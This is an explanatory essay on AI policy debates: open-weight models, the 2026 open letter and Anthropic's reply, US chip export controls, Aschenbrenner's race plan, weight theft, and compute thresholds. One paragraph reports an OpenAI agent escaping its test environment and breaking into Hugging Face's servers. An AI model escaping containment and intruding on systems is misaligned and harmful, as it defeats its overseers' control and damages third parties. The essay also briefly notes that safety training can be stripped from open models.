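They also don't say whether any model would be too dangerous to publish. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon has claimed that it is inconsistent to expect AGI and support open source. Mowshowitz thought that went too far, because a person can expect AGI and still favour openness up to some level of capability. He thought people should not want to publish AGI itself.

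In July 2026, eighteen months after R1's release, Mowshowitz conceded that the level at which open models become dangerous "has proven higher than I expected". This supports the account on timing but does not refute his argument. He expected open models to match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos within about a year.

### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

Kimi K3 turned this disagreement into a fight over American policy. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese labs accused of distillation. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Hugging Face and 20 other organisations responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed that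 weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Microsoft has since counted more than 270 signatories.

The signatories also warn against concentrated power. If a few closed models run everything, they say, each becomes a "single point of failure", and outsiders cannot see when one has been breached or has gone wrong. They argue that competition among open models would keep the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They concede that developers cannot control weights after release, but say defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

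Teortaxes would presumably like some of this, but the letter's goal is American leadership, and the account rejects the contest between nations. Mowshowitz pointed out that many of the signatories stand to profit, because they sell chips, cloud services and applications, and customers have more to spend on those when the models are free. He also thought the letter relied too heavily on the history of open-source software, since programmers can read and repair source code but nobody can find a dangerous tendency by reading billions of parameters.

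Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July it published a position by Dario Amodei, its chief executive, who said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression. He argued that openness hardly matters to that danger, because the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese lab trained in secret for the army.

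Amodei and Teortaxes both fear concentrated power, but they differ over whose power to fear. Amodei wants to keep authoritarian states from taking the lead in AI, partly by denying China advanced chips. The account's slogan also applies to democracies and American companies.

Amodei's second worry was misuse, where he did think open models were riskier because their makers cannot monitor or withdraw them. He rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he suggested, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years even when it goes well. He therefore wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all models, open or closed, except less capable ones.

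In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, the programmer Xe Iaso (2026) argued that compulsory testing is effectively a ban and would confine advanced AI to large companies. Iaso runs a small Qwen model at home for private data, and Amodei's exemption would probably cover it. The objection has more force for the strongest models. Anyone can remove an open model's safety training, so testers should test the model without it, and every open model with a dangerous underlying ability would then fail. Alexander noted that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, but that Amodei did not say in Anthropic's statement what should happen to them then.

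An incident that same month gave both sides an argument. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The escape suggests that AI development is not going smoothly. But the agent came from a closed lab, and keeping its weights private had not contained it. Iaso added that Hugging Face then needed an AI model's help responding to the attack, and that people who run their own models can decide which security questions are acceptable.

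No named writer quotes Teortaxes responding to the letter or to Anthropic. Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, concedes more to the account's side than most rationalists would. He expects closed labs to stay about six months ahead, which would give them time to warn everyone else, and he expects governments to act after the first small disaster. Until then, he thinks, supporters of open weights deserve the chance to prove him wrong. He admits that waiting carries one serious risk. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that a very large attack may become possible before any small one happens.

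Mowshowitz also expects governments to react late, and he thinks people who care about freedom should dread that reaction. Once a dangerous model is on thousands of private computers, a state that wants to stop its use has to monitor what people do on them. He thinks everyone would have been "a lot more free" if the model had been kept private.

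## Why does the account oppose chip controls, compute rules and the race with China?

A government cannot recall published weights, but it can still control the chips used to train and run models. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most advanced chips from China. Teortaxes opposes that policy, along with laws based on training compute and the idea that America must win a race. Named writers quote little of what the account has said on these subjects, and none of the posts they quote contains a case against export controls, discusses Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for beating China, or mentions California's SB 1047. The account's posts about DeepSeek are relevant, though some of them support the policies it opposes.

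### How the controls work

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists the controls' stated aims as stopping China from buying or making advanced chips and limiting the AI and other computing that such chips make possible. The main rules date from October 2022, when the Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling the most powerful chips to China. They also cover chipmaking machines and apply to foreign manufacturers that use American technology.

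To define a powerful chip, officials multiplied the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The limit was 4,800. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The 2022 rule restricted a chip above the limit only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, but its slower links kept it within the rules. The Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test a year later.

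*Where the Chips Fall*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, lists the reliance on link speed as one of several early misjudgements. Officials also underestimated how far a company could get by combining many weaker chips. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor, although the rules were meant to limit Chinese manufacturers to the older 14- or 16-nanometre generation.

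### Whether the controls slow Chinese labs

Dario Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued against the common view that V3 and R1 showed the controls had failed. He published it in January 2025, a little over a week after R1 came out. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold each year. V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, so its low cost was roughly in line with that trend. He added that companies spend the savings on a more capable model, and whoever has more chips still gets further.

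Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek had tens of thousands of chips. He thought smugglers might supply that many, but could not hide a trade in millions, which would be worth tens of billions of dollars. In his view, if China got millions of chips, there would be two AI powers, and China might put more of its effort into military uses. Without them, the United States and its allies would be the only ones with such AI for a time, and might use it to extend their lead.

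The account's posts from the same month fit this argument surprisingly well. Teortaxes blamed a shortage of compute both for R1's missing features and for DeepSeek's failure to match o3 immediately. If DeepSeek was short of chips, the controls were probably having some effect. Teortaxes could still think them unjust or unwise, but could not easily say they had no effect.

Liang has since said much the same, telling investors in the remarks that leaked in July 2026 that DeepSeek was limited by chips, not money. American rules contribute to the shortage, but Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's products. Still, Liang talked of acquiring "noncompliant" chips, which suggests that he would buy more Nvidia hardware if he could.

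The controls did have a large loophole. They restricted where chips could go but not who could use them, so a Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in a data centre in another country without importing any. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information, chips abroad were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3. So part of the best evidence that China could keep up under the controls is a model that Moonshot built by getting around them.

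On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department closed much of that loophole. Anyone supplying American chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if the centre gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 H100s. That is very little by frontier standards. Pre-training V3 on 750 chips would have taken 148 days instead of 54, and V3 is a two-year-old model about a quarter the size of K3. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, adds that the rule imposes new licence requirements on five countries with a high risk of diversion, mostly in Southeast Asia. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

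A week after the rule took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported delays at two labs, citing people familiar with the matter:

- Zhipu, now also called Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.
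- Moonshot usually leaves six months between major models. It expects that to become twelve months or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely, which by KIberblick's reckoning would put Kimi K4 in the middle of 2027.

Neither delay is good evidence yet that the rule works. GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule took effect, and one of the sources blamed this partly on OpenAI and Anthropic getting better at preventing distillation. K4 is not late, because six months from K3's announcement would be mid-January. The sources are anonymous, and a lab that expects to disappoint its customers may find it convenient to blame Washington. In the same week Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a model with only 750 billion parameters that the company says matches models three or four times its size. If that is true, Zhipu has made up for part of its shortage through better design, as DeepSeek did with V2.

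Still, the new rule is a fairer test of Amodei's argument than anything before it. Until now, defenders of controls could blame a loophole for each Chinese success, and critics could reply that there would always be another. Amodei's case will look much weaker if Moonshot releases a competitive K4 early in 2027 without its foreign chips, but critics will find it hard to keep saying that controls fail if Chinese labs fall a year or more behind.

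### Whether they build up a rival

Controls could slow Chinese labs now and still be a mistake if they push China into making its own chips. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, made this case after the November rule in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, arguing that Washington is driving Chinese companies towards local suppliers and so creating the competitor it fears. He added that American AI labs support the controls partly to protect themselves from competition. Amodei, who runs one of those labs, denied in his 2025 essay that controls were a way to avoid competition.

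The restrictions cost American companies sales. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* found that they had cut China off from equipment it needs for the next generation of chips, but also that China was investing more at home and American firms were losing market share. Those firms fund their research from sales, so the loss could make them less competitive over time.

It is harder to show that the controls caused China's effort. According to the Congressional Research Service, Beijing adopted its plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main American rules. Mueller cites the $47 billion third phase of the state's Big Fund, launched in May 2024, as proof of Beijing's determination. The date fits the claim that controls provoked more spending, but Beijing had wanted its own chips for a decade and might have spent the money anyway.

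The Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* argues instead that Chinese factories advanced because the United States restricted finished chips much more tightly than the machines and parts needed to make them. McGuire (2025), in testimony to a House committee, likewise called controls on chipmaking equipment America's most decisive leverage. This explanation implies that Washington should close the gaps in its controls, whereas the view that pressure makes China's industry grow implies that it should relax them.

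Rhodium Group's estimates help to show how much depends on this. It compared the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, at home or abroad, and projected the ratio for 2030:

| US policy | China's chip output grows slowly | China's chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent from American cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
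| Strict controls on chips, smuggling and renting | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls leave America further ahead whether growth is slow or quick. They bring no advantage in 2030 only if they themselves turn slow growth into quick growth, because strict controls with quick growth and looser controls with slow growth both give a ratio of 5:1. Even then, they would have gained America time, since Rhodium expects them to double its advantage in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1. Wessner (2026) similarly concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership without investment at home.

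How much a delay matters depends on what happens during it. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls think AI may soon be able to build its own successors, in which case a lead of a year or two could be decisive. Jensen Huang of Nvidia sees this as one more step in the normal development of AI, and on that view America would do better to keep China dependent on its chips. Teortaxes seems closer to Anthropic than to Huang, since the account talks about AGIs as if they were coming. If it is right about that, a few years' delay matters a great deal, and its objection to the controls has to be about what Americans would do with the time.

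### The race and the stolen weights

That is the objection the account's profile supports. Someone who thinks the real contest is against "ape power centralization" has no reason to welcome the outcome Amodei described as good, in which only the United States and its allies have the strongest AI.

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the fullest plan for reaching it. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays, he argued from trends in compute and algorithms that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He argued that huge numbers of AIs doing AI research could then make a decade of progress in a year or less and produce superintelligence, which would give whoever held it a decisive military advantage. He wanted America to keep a lead of two years rather than two months, so that it would have time to slow down for safety. He also wanted the labs to guard their methods and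 weights against Chinese spies, and he expected the government to take over the work in a national project by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner did not count on the chip controls to hold China back. He thought China could make enough 7-nanometre chips and could build power stations faster than America, so he put more weight on security at the labs.

Aschenbrenner and Teortaxes disagree most about the project, a secret programme under one government that would put AI in fewer hands than almost any other arrangement. Aschenbrenner argued that somebody will hold this power, and that an elected government with courts and a military chain of command is safer than a startup or the Chinese Communist Party. The account denies in its slogan that the choice is so narrow, but the slogan is not evidence that a world with many superintelligences would be stable.

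The release of R1 is a better argument against the plan. Aschenbrenner treated the labs' secret methods as being as valuable as a far larger cluster of chips. OpenAI kept the reasoning behind o1 hidden, but DeepSeek published a working method four months later. Distillation may have helped, but the argument still holds, because a lab that sells access to a model cannot hide the model's answers. Tighter security would do little to protect a lead that rivals can close through their own experiments.

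In 2026 Teortaxes said that China could probably steal the weights of an AGI, but that "it wouldn't take CCP", most likely meaning that a much weaker thief than the Chinese state could steal them. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) gives some support for this. In July the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts. That does not mean it could have copied a model, which may fill terabytes and which a lab can guard separately. But if a startup can get that far, a state that can bribe people and keep trying for years can presumably get further.

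People draw different conclusions from this weakness. Aschenbrenner wanted much tighter security at the labs. Harjas argues that America should stop its labs from building more advanced models until they are secure, since a stolen model would wipe out the country's lead at the worst moment. Someone who shares the account's worldview would see the same weakness as evidence that a permanent monopoly is impossible, and so would see little point in racing for one.

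But theft also makes chip controls more useful, which weakens Teortaxes's case against them. A stolen model needs hardware to run. A thief with a few thousand chips could run some copies of an AGI, while the lab that built it could run vastly more and use them to develop the next one. If weights are easy to steal and methods are easy to copy, chips are the main thing one country can still keep from another.

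Amodei's own argument has meanwhile changed. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes a September essay in which Amodei argued that the AI industry must slow itself down. He still wanted Washington to keep the best chips and the machines that make them out of China, and to stop smuggling and remote access. Rhodium Group explains that these positions are connected because, if AI is dangerous enough to need a speed limit, America can accept one only if China slows down too. Objecting to American dominance does not fully answer this argument, because someone who doesn't care about American dominance might still want everyone to slow down. China's commerce ministry rejected the essay.

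The alternative to slowing China by force is to agree on limits with it, and there has been a little progress toward that. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November and said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". China's short record of the meeting adds hardly any detail. A few days earlier, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, had warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took it to be the journal's own view. Still, the warning is hard to reconcile with the account's 2025 prediction that the Party would remain unaware of what DeepSeek was doing. It also weakens the case for a race, which is easier to justify if the other side cannot see the danger.

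### Training thresholds

Export controls limit who can get compute. Other laws let developers use as much as they like but impose duties on them once a model's training exceeds a set amount. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and a training cost of more than $100 million.

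V3 shows the weakness of such thresholds. At six operations per active parameter per token, its training took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an estimate that comes from neither DeepSeek nor a regulator. That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. Even if the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost $3 million, the top of the rough range that Mowshowitz used, and ran as efficiently as V3's, the total would be about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. So R1, which shook the stock market and which anyone could strip of its refusals, would have fallen below both thresholds.

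The mixture-of-experts design explains much of this. If V3 had used all 671 billion parameters for every token, its training would have taken about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the European threshold of 10²⁵. The large version of V4, with 49 billion active parameters, would reach that threshold only after about 34 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3 was trained on. Distillation makes compute an even weaker guide to ability, because a small model can gain skills that somebody else paid to develop.

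A fixed compute threshold therefore catches less and less as methods improve, and a company that worked to save compute also escapes regulation. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He said a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

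*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defends thresholds as a first filter, not a precise measure of danger. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and regulators can apply the rule without agreeing on which abilities are dangerous. The rule also spares small developers, whose models use far too little compute to reach the threshold. Regulators can then test the few models that cross it and stop regulating the harmless ones.

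The European Commission can also adjust its threshold, and it can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as the model's abilities or its number of business users. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise California's threshold from 2027. These powers address the complaint that the thresholds will go out of date, provided that officials act quickly. However, a lower threshold would cover more small developers and university groups, many of which publish their weights.

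Open developers had a particular reason to dislike SB 1047, which would have made developers consider, before release, the harm that modified versions of their models might do. A company that has published its weights can't watch for such changes or block them, as a company with a closed model can. The bill could have discouraged American companies from publishing their largest models, though it did not ban open weights and its compute threshold was far above anything DeepSeek had trained at the time.

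California passed a less demanding law in its place, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ and requires developers above it to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state's technology department must review the definitions every year and recommend changes. In Europe, the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission the power to enforce them from August 2026. The Act exempts open models from some of its documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk.
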